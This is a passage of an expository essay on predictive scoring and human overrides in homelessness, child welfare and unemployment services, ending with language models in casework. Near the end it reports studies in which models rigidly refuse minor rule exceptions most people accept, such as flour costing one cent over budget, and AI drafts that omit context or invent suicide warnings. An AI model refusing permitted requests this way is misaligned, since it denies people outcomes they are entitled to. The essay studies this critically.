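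Molly Brown and colleagues (2018) studied about 1,500 people in a Midwestern county and found that the same person could get quite different scores from the tool at different interviews. They also found that the total score did not predict who would return to homeless services. In 2019 C4 Innovations, a research and training organisation, examined data from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington and found that people of colour got lower priority scores than white people. OrgCode announced soon afterwards that it would phase the tool out, and many places replaced it with tools of their own.

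Allegheny County replaced its interview-based assessment in 2020 with a model that uses the county's records to predict jail stays, psychiatric hospital stays and frequent emergency room visits. This spares people the interview and avoids the problem of guarded answers, but someone who has stayed out of jail and hospital may look less needy than they are.

Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle who should get the housing. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person's baseline risk, meaning what will probably happen without help, from the difference that help would make. A prediction alone can be enough to act on when the effect of acting is already known. A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella because everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about what a flat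 will do for a particular person.

Suppose an agency has one flat and two applicants. A man has an 80 percent chance of being homeless again in two years without the flat and a 70 percent chance with it, perhaps because he needs medical care that the flat doesn't provide. A woman's chance would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. A score based on baseline risk ranks the man first, but housing him would reduce the expected number of homeless people by only 0.1, compared with 0.4 for housing the woman.

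This does not settle the matter in her favour. Raji and colleagues accept that helping the worst-off first is an important value, and baseline risk is easier to estimate because the agency doesn't have to work out what would have happened otherwise. The man's poor prospects with the flat could also be a reason to offer him something better. Raji and colleagues object to agencies making this choice without noticing, by adopting a tool that somebody else has built around one answer.

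Child protection scores have the same limit. A high predicted chance that a child will be removed from home is a reason to visit, since an investigation is partly meant to find out what is going on. But the agency can't learn from the score whether treatment for a parent's addiction, a few months' rent or foster care would help the child. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly criticised these tools for focusing on what is wrong with families and ignoring their strengths. It also cites a study of tools that used a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict maltreatment, when the same information could have helped to assess whether the agency's services worked.

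### A child's needs and the foster parents' pay

Agencies also reuse scores for purposes their designers never intended. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports a two-year study of a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that looks after children on the state's behalf. Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the researchers interviewed 20 staff, most of them experienced.

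Caseworkers there had to fill in CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a 104-item assessment, when a child entered care or changed homes, and then every six months. Its designers meant it to help the people around a child discuss the child's needs and plan care. The state had turned it into a formula that also determined which mental health services to offer, which of five levels of foster home the child should go to, and how much to pay the foster parents, who received more for a child with greater needs.

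This gave everyone involved a reason to make the child look worse. Caseworkers thought the basic payment was too low and feared losing good foster homes, because children do badly when they move repeatedly. Experienced workers taught new ones how to raise the score without attracting attention. Some foster parents also pushed for higher scores. A supervisor described people who had received $1,500 for one child and then demanded the same amount for the next, whatever that child was like.

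Staff did not always inflate scores for cynical financial reasons. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to look after the child full-time. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so staff could not record a crisis they knew was coming, and they raised the scores in advance. This was a sensible judgement about a particular child, but, like the American veterans' doctors, they could act on it only by entering false information.

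Even when scoring was honest, the next assessment lowered foster parents' pay if they got a child to therapy and the child's behaviour improved. A supervisor said that the most dedicated foster parents could end up with half the pay of those who made no effort. A therapist said that children often behave worse when therapy starts to work, which the score could not distinguish from a real decline.

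Because of the false scores, some children went to services they didn't need. When no suitable residential centre had a place, staff changed the answers again so that the child could go to a home with a vacancy. A risk model later trained on these records would reflect foster payments and bed shortages as well as children's mental health.

Saxena and Guha studied one agency, and managers elsewhere may handle CANS better. But the incentive does not depend on anything specific to Wisconsin. The state could have removed much of it by setting payments separately from CANS and keeping them steady for a while after a child improved. The agency's own tool, 7ei, caused fewer problems. Staff used it to discuss seven aspects of a child's life and to follow changes over time, and it did not set anyone's pay. It required a lot of training and long meetings, which may be difficult for an agency with high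 caseworker turnover.

### Adoption, withdrawal and the 2026 federal push

Several agencies have dropped risk scores or plans for them. Illinois ended its programme in 2017 after the software rated thousands of children as having at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury but did not flag some children who did die. Los Angeles County dropped an early tool but later adopted another. Oregon stopped using its screening model in June 2022 because of concerns about its effect on Black families, and California's state government abandoned a plan for one.

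Allegheny has kept its tool despite similar criticism. According to Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), the US Justice Department was reportedly examining the tool in 2023, after the Associated Press raised questions about bias and transparency. The county replied that the tool had reduced racial disparities and that staff made the final decisions. Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado also use such tools. In a 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, 11 states reported using some form of predictive analytics in child welfare, but few agencies have adopted risk models like Allegheny's.

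The US Department of Health and Human Services wants many more agencies to use predictive models. In March 2026 its Administration for Children and Families (ACF) published *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, which argues that the checklists most agencies use are slow, prone to error and barely predictive. It says models that draw on existing records would be more accurate and save staff time. In May ACF offered agencies money to try them (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). ACF hopes the models will keep low-risk families out of the system and find urgent cases sooner, which would help it reach its goal of one available foster home for every child who needs one.

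In August ACF chose ten recipients: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000 for a three-year project that was due to start on 30 September. Some projects will score hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork. Alex Adams, who runs ACF, told StateScoop that all the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making" (*ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*). States can also claim back half of certain costs from the federal government without waiting for another round of grants.

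*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (Administration for Children and Families [ACF], 2026) sets conditions that address some of the models' known weaknesses. Agencies must keep checking the model's weights, explain how they will test whether a threshold suits their area, and give staff opportunities to override it. They must also involve families in design and oversight. But the notice bars agencies from spending the money on diversity and equity activities, including research, as far as the law permits. ACF's case for the models includes evidence that they reduce disparities, but an agency may now hesitate to use its grant to test whether its own model does.

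## What happens when a worker can override the system

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) requires agencies that take its grants to let staff override a risk score. Many governments have made the same compromise and let agencies use software that makes mistakes as long as a person can override it. This safeguard can fail when the person accepts a result that the case file plainly contradicts, or rejects a good result and makes a worse decision.

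Most of the good evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where workers often override the system's scores and seem to do so with some skill. Clerks in Poland's job centres had a similar power but almost never used it.

### Spotting a wrong score

A fault in Allegheny County's screening tool let researchers test whether workers notice mistakes. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, some database queries returned zeros instead of real records, so the software showed screeners some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and examined how screeners had handled 11,802 reports that they were free to dismiss.

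Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a case with the high-risk label, and they investigated 66 percent of these cases. They were better than chance at recognising false alarms, but still investigated 57 percent of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

Screeners did much better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of cases whose correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the others. Even when the software had understated a high-risk child's score by more than 12 points, screeners were about as likely to investigate as when it had displayed the high-risk label. Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners had noticed real problems. Among the families they visited in the 11-to-15 range, investigators opened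 a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others.

The screeners had the advantage of knowing the details of the call and being able to open the county's records themselves, where they could see the history that the software had missed. They had also learned the job before the county had a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool arrives will be as good at reading the raw records, and nobody knows yet.

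This kind of mistake was also easy to catch, because the correct information was available to anyone who looked. But if a score is too high because the model learned from biased removals, the screener has nothing to check it against. The records may accurately list three earlier investigations without showing that a white family in the same situation would have had only one.

### How workers argue with a score

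Douglas County, Colorado, uses a similar tool, and its child protection agency let researchers film the meetings where teams decide which reports to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see scores. These teams discussed the family's history and the new report and reached an initial view before looking up the score. Each report took about 12 minutes on average.

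If the score matched the team's view, the team moved on to the next report. Workers had little use for mid-range scores, and one described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the actual chance of removal for each score, which could have helped, but nobody discussed it.

Teams discussed the tool longest when its score contradicted their own judgement. Workers usually looked for reasons the score was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to old history and could not reflect a recent divorce or a parent's decision to stop taking medication. One team dismissed a report despite a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.

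Many of these arguments were sound. The score did not use the new allegation, so workers had good reason to think it could miss an injury the caller described. But workers also misunderstood the tool. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the Douglas model did not include that information. A few admitted they had not read the training materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to dismiss a report of physical abuse because it lacked important information. A score of 16 prompted a worker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had planned to take no action on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that report and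 proposed a single investigation. Both changes seem sensible, and they led to more scrutiny of the family.

The scores had no statistically significant link to the teams' decisions. The sample was small, the tool was new, and the workers knew that researchers were watching them. The transcripts do not record what happened to the children afterwards, so they cannot show whether the teams were right to trust their own judgement.

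### Whether workers' judgement improves on the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial that followed 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022 in a large Colorado county, apparently Larimer. The team could see a score like Allegheny's for a random half or so of the families, and no score for the rest. The score did not set a default decision, and workers could ignore it without giving a reason. They looked at it in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available.

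Grimon and Mills measured harm through statewide hospital records, which the tool's designers had not used. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations. The index result is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and the injury result narrowly misses significance. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because all six kinds of visit became less common and children whose scores were temporarily unavailable did no better than the control group.

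Teams made better choices about which families to investigate when they could see the score, but they did not do so by following it. With or without it, they investigated about the same share of families, and they were hardly more likely to investigate a child with a high score than one with a low score. When the score was available, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without it, and the children whom teams decided not to visit later had fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment.

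A score can improve decisions even when workers don't follow it, and the best clue to why is in the teams' notes. Teams with a score wrote more about siblings, custody, and what was new in the family's situation. The score summarised a long history, which may have left workers more time to consider how the latest call fitted into it. Suppose a child scores 18 because of several reports about a father who has since moved away. A team that only follows the score will investigate, but a team that asks what produced it may find that the latest call is about something minor. Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

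Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted the same conversation. Timing may also matter, because teams in this trial saw the score before they finished deliberating, whereas the Douglas teams had already formed a view they could defend.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the agency would probably have done worse than it did if it had followed the score automatically. This estimate depends on modelling, because leaving a group of real children to the algorithm alone would have been neither legal nor practical. The trial also belongs to a research programme led by Vaithianathan, who developed the tool, and Putnam-Hornstein. Using hospital records is a good protection against wishful thinking, but a trial by an unconnected team would be valuable.

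### Race, with and without the workers

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used Allegheny's data to compare screeners' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, they calculated what would have happened between 2016 and 2018 if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk.

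| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races, which by itself could widen a gap measured in percentage points. But the disparity would also have been larger as a ratio. Black children would have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 1.16 times when screeners decided.

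Screeners' departures from the tool therefore seem to have prevented it from adding to the disparity. They did not remove the existing disparity, since the overall gap was nearly the same before and after the county introduced the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a much larger improvement among the highest-risk reports, so both results can be right.

These are corrected figures. After Cheng and colleagues published their original paper, the county sent them better data and advised them to process it differently. The main finding about race still held, but the accuracy result reversed. The tool was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners in the original analysis and 2 points less accurate in the new one. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was more accurate. They also point out that "accuracy" here means predicting the outcomes the tool was built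 to predict, which interviews had shown workers were not trying to do.

In the Colorado trial, the scores may have helped to correct workers' decisions. Without a score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average predicted risk than other children with similar risk. With a score, that gap disappeared. The evidence is limited, because the trial included only about 170 Black children and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20. An earlier draft of the paper also reported strong statistical evidence that the tool reduced disparities in harm to children. Grimon and Mills later found that this evidence came from an error in how they had used their statistical software. The corrected estimates still show large reductions, but they are uncertain.

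### Why Polish clerks almost always accepted the result

In 2014 Poland's job centres began to use software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A clerk entered 24 pieces of information, some from the person's registration and the rest from an interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to pick each answer from a list. One list, for example, had 22 possible obstacles to returning to work. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About two-thirds of people were in the second profile, which received most of the resources. About 30 percent were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness, disability or addiction, and in practice job centres had little to offer them.

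The clerk could refuse the computer's choice of profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by Jedrzej Niklas, cites early statistics showing that clerks did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Allegheny's screeners, by comparison, dismissed about a third of the cases that the tool flagged for investigation.

Few people in the system seem to have thought the profiles were nearly always right, yet clerks rarely overrode them. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted changes. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile. Clerks could have moved some of these people to a profile with more help, but mostly left them where they were.

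Niklas says the main reason is a lack of time to consider cases in detail. The American teams had several people in a room and often spent ten minutes or more on one family. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe studies in other fields of "automation bias", the habit of following a computer's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. They report that time pressure and complex tasks can make it worse. Pilots in highly automated cockpits are a well-known example of this bias.

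Clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. A clerk who accepted a bad profile could blame the software, but one who changed a profile had to defend the choice personally. Whether fear of blame makes workers defer to the computer depends on which mistake they expect to be punished for. In child protection, the worst outcome for a worker is to dismiss a report about a child who then dies. After deciding to dismiss a report, one Douglas team worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score". Eiermann and colleagues report that in a larger trial in that county, teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, perhaps for this reason.

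Agencies may have good reason to keep checking overrides. In Allegheny, screeners often overrode the default even though they needed a supervisor's approval. Some of the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review finds that people rely less blindly on software when they have to account for their decisions. Checking probably does the most damage when supervisors ask for reasons only from staff who disagree with the software, because staff can then avoid questions by agreeing with it.

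Lack of information was another problem in Poland. Allegheny's screeners could compare a score with the call and the records, but the Polish government kept its scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them, partly by going to court. Unemployed people had no right to learn how the computer had chosen their profile or to ask a person to intervene, so they could not easily give a clerk a reason to change the profile. According to an article published by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, the system confused clerks as well as claimants, and its rules made profiles difficult to change.

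The figure of 1 in 100 probably understates how much discretion clerks used. They chose the answers from the lists, and Niklas reports that they adjusted some results to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks who did this would appear in the official statistics as accepting the computer's result. The Wisconsin caseworkers who inflated children's CANS scores used their discretion in a similar way.

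The system before profiling did not reliably produce good judgement either. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the profiling tool, recounts criticism that the old system left too much to clerks' discretion, varied by location and gave better access to people with more skills, who were easier to place in jobs. The government introduced profiling to make decisions more consistent, so clerks could not override it without working against that aim. After a ruling by the Constitutional Court in 2018, the government decided to abolish profiling by the end of 2019.

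### Can a human safeguard make things worse?

Poland's clerks did little to protect anyone, but their presence allowed the government to describe the software as advisory. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that the same problem can arise with human oversight elsewhere. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Few of them contained evidence that people could do the job.

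Green argues that a rule requiring human oversight gives false reassurance, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably judge when to trust an algorithm and when to override it. The rule lets an agency adopt a tool that would otherwise be unacceptable, and when the tool causes harm, managers and vendors can blame the frontline worker who failed to stop it. The public is then worse off than if nobody had presented the worker as a safeguard.

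The child protection studies are evidence against the first step, at least as a claim about all workplaces. Allegheny's screeners caught many wrong scores, and the Colorado trial suggests that workers with a score can protect children better than workers alone. Green might reply that conditions were unusually favourable, because the workers had time, training, colleagues and access to the records. The Colorado agency also told its workers plainly that the score was only one source of information. A law that says only that "a human must make the final decision" guarantees none of these conditions, and a decision by a Polish clerk would satisfy it.

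The second step is somewhat persuasive even where workers are good at overriding. A worker can correct individual cases but cannot change the formula, the threshold or the model's training data. If an agency uses a tool that wrongly flags thousands of poor families, even a skilled screener will miss some of the errors, and whether a family escapes investigation will depend on which screener handles its case. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring benefit applications could not stop the tax authority from using nationality to select those applications.

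Green would let agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Some tools would be rejected however many people supervised them, for instance because they violated fundamental rights.

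This is a reasonable demand, and Poland's system would have struggled to meet it. But an agency often cannot know how its workers will respond to a tool until they use it, and laboratory studies with invented cases are a poor substitute. A limited trial like the one in Colorado can provide the evidence, as long as the agency is willing to stop if the results are bad. Green's proposal also has a drawback when the existing decisions are poor. While an agency gathers evidence about a score, screeners continue to make the inconsistent decisions that led it to consider one.

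### When overrides are scarce

Even a skilled and confident worker may not be able to override every result that looks wrong. Supervisors may tolerate only a few overrides, or each one may use up a scarce housing place. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when such a worker should override and when to wait.

In their model, two households arrive in each period and the agency has one place to give. The default gives it to the worse-off household, but the worker can override this if the other household would benefit more. The gain from an override is how much more the other household would benefit, or zero if it would not benefit more. The worker sees the gain, but has only a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods.

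An override used today is unavailable tomorrow. The worker should therefore use one only if today's gain is at least as large as the value of keeping it. Let W(t, k) be the expected total gain from having k overrides with t periods left. The threshold today is then

W(t − 1, k) − W(t − 1, k − 1),

which is how much better off the worker would be tomorrow with the extra override than without it. The threshold falls as time runs out, because there are fewer chances left to use the override. It also falls when the worker has more overrides to spare.

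In a small example, a caseworker has two periods and can override the system once. In each period, there is a 50% chance that the default is already best. Otherwise, the gain from overriding follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10, so small gains are common and large ones increasingly rare.

In the last period, the caseworker has no reason to save the override, so they will use it for any gain. Half the time there is no gain, and the other half the gain averages 10, so an override kept for the last period is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The caseworker should therefore use the override in the first period only if the gain is above 5, which means using it for a gain of 6 but not for a gain of 4.

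If an override would help in the first period, the chance that the gain exceeds 5 is e^(−5/10), or about 61 percent. The caseworker will therefore use the override in the first period about 30 percent of the time (half of 61 percent). Exponential gains have the convenient property that those above 5 average 5 + 10 = 15. The expected total is

0.303 × 15 + 0.697 × 5 ≈ 8.0.

A caseworker who uses the override at the first opportunity does slightly worse. Half the time, the caseworker uses it in the first period for an average gain of 10. The other half of the time, the override is still available in the last period, where it is worth 5. The expected total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

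Patience adds about 7 percent, but about 20 percent of the time the caseworker will see in the first period that the other household would benefit more and still follow the default, because the gain is below 5. The patient caseworker is also more likely to finish with the override unused (35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent). An auditor who saw only the unused override might conclude that the caseworker had not been paying attention. If the agency allowed two overrides, the threshold in the first period would be zero, so the caseworker would never have to pass over a household to save an override.

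Now suppose every gain doubles, so the average is 20. An override kept for the last period is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the threshold doubles too. The chance that a gain exceeds it is still e^(−10/20), or about 61 percent, and the caseworker still overrides in the first period 30 percent of the time. Doubling the gains therefore doubles the expected total to about 16.1 without changing the caseworker's behaviour.

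Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of periods and overrides, and for a broad class of distributions. Multiplying every benefit by the same positive number multiplies both today's gain and the value of waiting, so it doesn't change which is larger. Adding a fixed amount to every benefit also has no effect, because it cancels out when the worker compares the two households. A manager therefore cannot tell from the override rate alone how much is at stake. Two offices could override equally often even if mistakes lead to a few uncomfortable nights in one and deaths in the other.

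The shape of the distribution of gains affects behaviour. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, the worker should wait for an enormous one. In the two-period case, the chance of overriding in the first period is about 33 percent for a distribution with few extreme gains (the half-normal), about 20 percent for one of the more spread-out distributions tested, and below 1 percent in an extreme example.

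The model gives priority to whoever would benefit most over whoever is worse off. Housing scores involve the same ethical choice. Real workers also have to guess how much a household will benefit. A worker who knows that a family faces immediate danger may have a duty to act, even if a larger gain might be possible next week.

### Overrides in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offered more support but was scarcer. The caseworkers had no scoring tool or written default, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict the usual placement. They counted an override whenever a caseworker chose the other placement. By this measure, caseworkers overrode the usual choice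 about 21 percent of the time.

Overrides changed with the number of free places. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would send someone to a shelter instead fell by about 5 percent for each extra household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. Overrides from a predicted shelter place to transitional housing became somewhat more common, although the evidence for this was weaker. When more people had left the shelters, caseworkers shifted placements towards shelters. This fits the model, in which an override is less difficult when places are easier to find.

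Caseworkers also overrode the system more often early in the week and early in the federal budget year, which begins in October. The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in November and December than in October. In the model, workers use overrides early when extreme gains are rare, so they have little reason to wait.

These patterns do not show that caseworkers were rationing overrides as the model recommends. Nobody recorded how much each household would have gained from the other placement, so the researchers could not check whether caseworkers used a threshold. There was also no known limit on overrides. Caseworkers who filled whatever beds were free, without thinking about next week, would respond to vacancies in much the same way. Mondays may be different because fewer staff work at weekends and difficult cases wait until the rest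 return. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge these explanations and present the calendar patterns as descriptive.

The measure of overrides is also uncertain. A more complex model predicted placements much better than the simple tree, so some apparent overrides may have been routine decisions that followed a rule too complicated for the tree to capture. Pokharel and colleagues argue that random errors in the tree would tend to hide real patterns rather than create false ones. This holds if the mix of households stays much the same from day to day, which they assume but cannot test. A stronger test would need an agency with a written default, a known limit on overrides, and records of how households fared after each placement.

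## Language models in casework and their handling of exceptions

A worker can sensibly override a system only if they know something about the client that the system missed. Workers get much of that knowledge from case notes, and language models now draft many of those notes.

In Britain the most common tools record a conversation between a social worker and a family, transcribe it and turn it into a case note, an assessment or a letter. In *Transcribing trust*, Parker (2025) names two: Minute, which a UK government team built for councils, and Magic Notes, from the company Beam. Some tools format the text to fit an agency's existing forms. By February 2026, 85 local authorities were using AI transcription in social care, according to CARE (2026), a Christian charity. Carey and Singh found that social workers also ask language models questions. Other systems, called agents, can take actions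 such as contacting a clinic or submitting a form. Most of the evidence about them comes from simulated cases.

The argument for transcription tools is that social workers spend too much of their week typing. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, said AI tools could almost halve the time they spend on paperwork, a claim quoted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that many of them said the tools saved time. But the councils' evaluations concentrated on efficiency and paid less attention to the people receiving care. Families benefit from the saved time if social workers spend it with them, but may not if councils respond by giving each social worker more cases.

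Some social workers found "gibberish" in the drafts, and a few tools produced false warnings that a person was thinking about suicide. Interviews with 39 people can establish that such errors happen, but not how often. Interviewees also disagreed about who or what was supposed to catch the errors. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a passage saying that social workers took full responsibility for the tools, but differed widely over how reliable the tools were and what it meant to have a "human in the loop". Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the study recommends, among other things, that councils state what they expect a tool to achieve when they buy it.

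### What a draft can leave out

A false warning about suicide is dangerous, but a social worker who reads the draft has a good chance of noticing it, whereas omissions are harder to spot. Suppose Ana tells her caseworker that she missed the appointment because the refuge is on the other side of the city and her bus was late. The tool writes, "Client missed appointment owing to transport problems." This is true, and a busy caseworker might approve it. The official who decides on her payment the following week then doesn't learn about the refuge.

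A draft can also change the meaning of something it includes. A man might mention that he thought about suicide after his divorce ten years ago, but not since. If the draft leaves out the date, the next reader will think he is in danger now, and a court might later treat the note as a reason to limit his contact with his children.

The caseworker has to remember the conversation or check the transcript to catch an omission, which is easier ten minutes after a visit than at the end of a day with five visits. Writing a note by hand also makes the worker decide what mattered, and a worker who only corrects a draft may skip that step. But people also forget things when they write their own notes. A transcript may preserve a remark about a refuge that a tired caseworker would have left out, provided somebody keeps it and reads it.

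Agencies could also use models to read case files. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* describes a study at a large Canadian child welfare agency, which was worried that it stayed involved with some families too long. Caseworkers agree on a service plan with each family, which includes activities such as learning to control anger, and write notes on every visit and phone call. The researchers tested whether a model could use these notes to follow a family's progress. They used Llama 3.1, which was small enough to run on a local computer, so that the records stayed private.

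The model summarised 6,031 notes from 100 cases and labelled whether each summary indicated progress on a planned activity. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand. The labels matched for 80 percent of the notes in the shortest cases, which lasted less than five months, and for 73 percent in cases that lasted longer than about eight months. Most of the errors were notes that the model wrongly labelled as progress. In one group of long cases, it did this for 47 percent of the notes that the researcher had judged irrelevant to the plan.

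Some of these errors had technical causes. The researchers had removed names from the notes, which made it harder to tell which parent had done what. The model also missed a note about a mother's psychiatric treatment because it did not connect the hospital's initials and the term "Form 1" with mental health. A larger, newer model would probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

Other notes were hard for people to judge too. One plan said the agency would get two separated parents to work with a mediator. The parents kept fighting, so the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits herself. The researchers were unsure whether this counted as progress on the plan. Their colleagues at the agency said a manager might decide it did not, because mediation was not the caseworker's job, but that caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family.

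Plans also go out of date. A plan might include an activity to improve communication between a parent and child, but then the parent is put under house arrest and cannot travel to see the child. A good caseworker turns to the new problem and stops mentioning the old activity in her notes. If managers used the model's answers to evaluate her work, she would appear to be neglecting the case even though she was using her judgement. The researchers did not propose this use, and they recommend such tools only as an aid to workers' discretion.

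### Exceptions that people grant and models refuse

Even with a complete record, a language model still has to decide what to do. Research on whether models can recognise exceptions predates their use as agents. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues examined whether models could predict when people would accept breaking a rule.

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked models to make the decision themselves. They gave 303 American adults and 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten short scenarios, each with a simple policy and six versions of a case that broke it by different amounts. In one scenario, a family applied for welfare with an income one dollar above the limit, and 79 percent of people approved the benefits. In another, a friend had asked for flour costing no more than $10, and 92 percent bought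 it at $10.01.

The models usually refused. The size of the violation had little effect on their decisions, whereas people became more flexible as it got smaller. Gemini models were the least rigid, but even they refused significantly more often than people did in 48 of the 60 versions.

Asking the models to think about ethics hardly helped. When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason as a consequentialist, who judges an action by its results, it still refused to buy the flour on the grounds that spending an extra cent might upset the friend and damage trust. Asking a smaller version of the model to reason step by step made only a slight difference.

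Further training worked better. The researchers trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash either on people's yes-or-no answers alone or on those answers with explanations, such as why a customer should not pay for a shirt that arrived torn. They measured the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's. For example, if 20 percent of people refuse a request and the model refuses it 95 percent of the time, the gap is 75 percentage points.

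| Average gap from people's refusal rate (percentage points) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The last row is the most encouraging, because it suggests that the models learned something more general than how to handle torn shirts. A further check ruled out that they had simply learned to refuse less. The evidence that explanations are better than bare answers is weaker. Explanations helped GPT-4o a great deal, even though it was given only 50, but Gemini did slightly better without them on the scenarios it had trained on.

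The models in this experiment are now old, and matching the public's answers is a questionable goal for a benefits agency. A family one dollar over the income limit looks deserving, but the next family is two dollars over, and an official usually has no legal power to pay either. The 303 people did not have to defend their decisions to an auditor or to the next family they would have to refuse. Their answers are better evidence about cases where the agency does have discretion.

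### Models compared with judges

Judges make a useful comparison because they know the law and have to apply it, unlike people answering a survey. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In the case, a woman was badly injured in a crash while her friend was driving, and a court had put her damages for pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

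Some of the judges had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the crash happened. The others had to work out which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both friends lived. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally expected answer every time. The judges gave it 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

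The experiment also varied which of the two friends seemed more sympathetic, and the judges did not favour that person, which is evidence against the idea that they were correcting a harsh law. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges may have used the discretion that the vaguer test gave them, but that would not explain any departures from the fixed rule. Whatever the explanation, the result for the injured woman was close to random.

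Sympathy did influence the 31 judges in an earlier experiment about an appeal in a war crimes case. They were more lenient towards a defendant who regretted the violence than towards one who mocked the tribunal, although the difference was legally irrelevant. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that GPT-4o ignored the defendant's attitude and followed precedent, much as law students had. The researchers tried and failed to prompt it to behave more like the judges.

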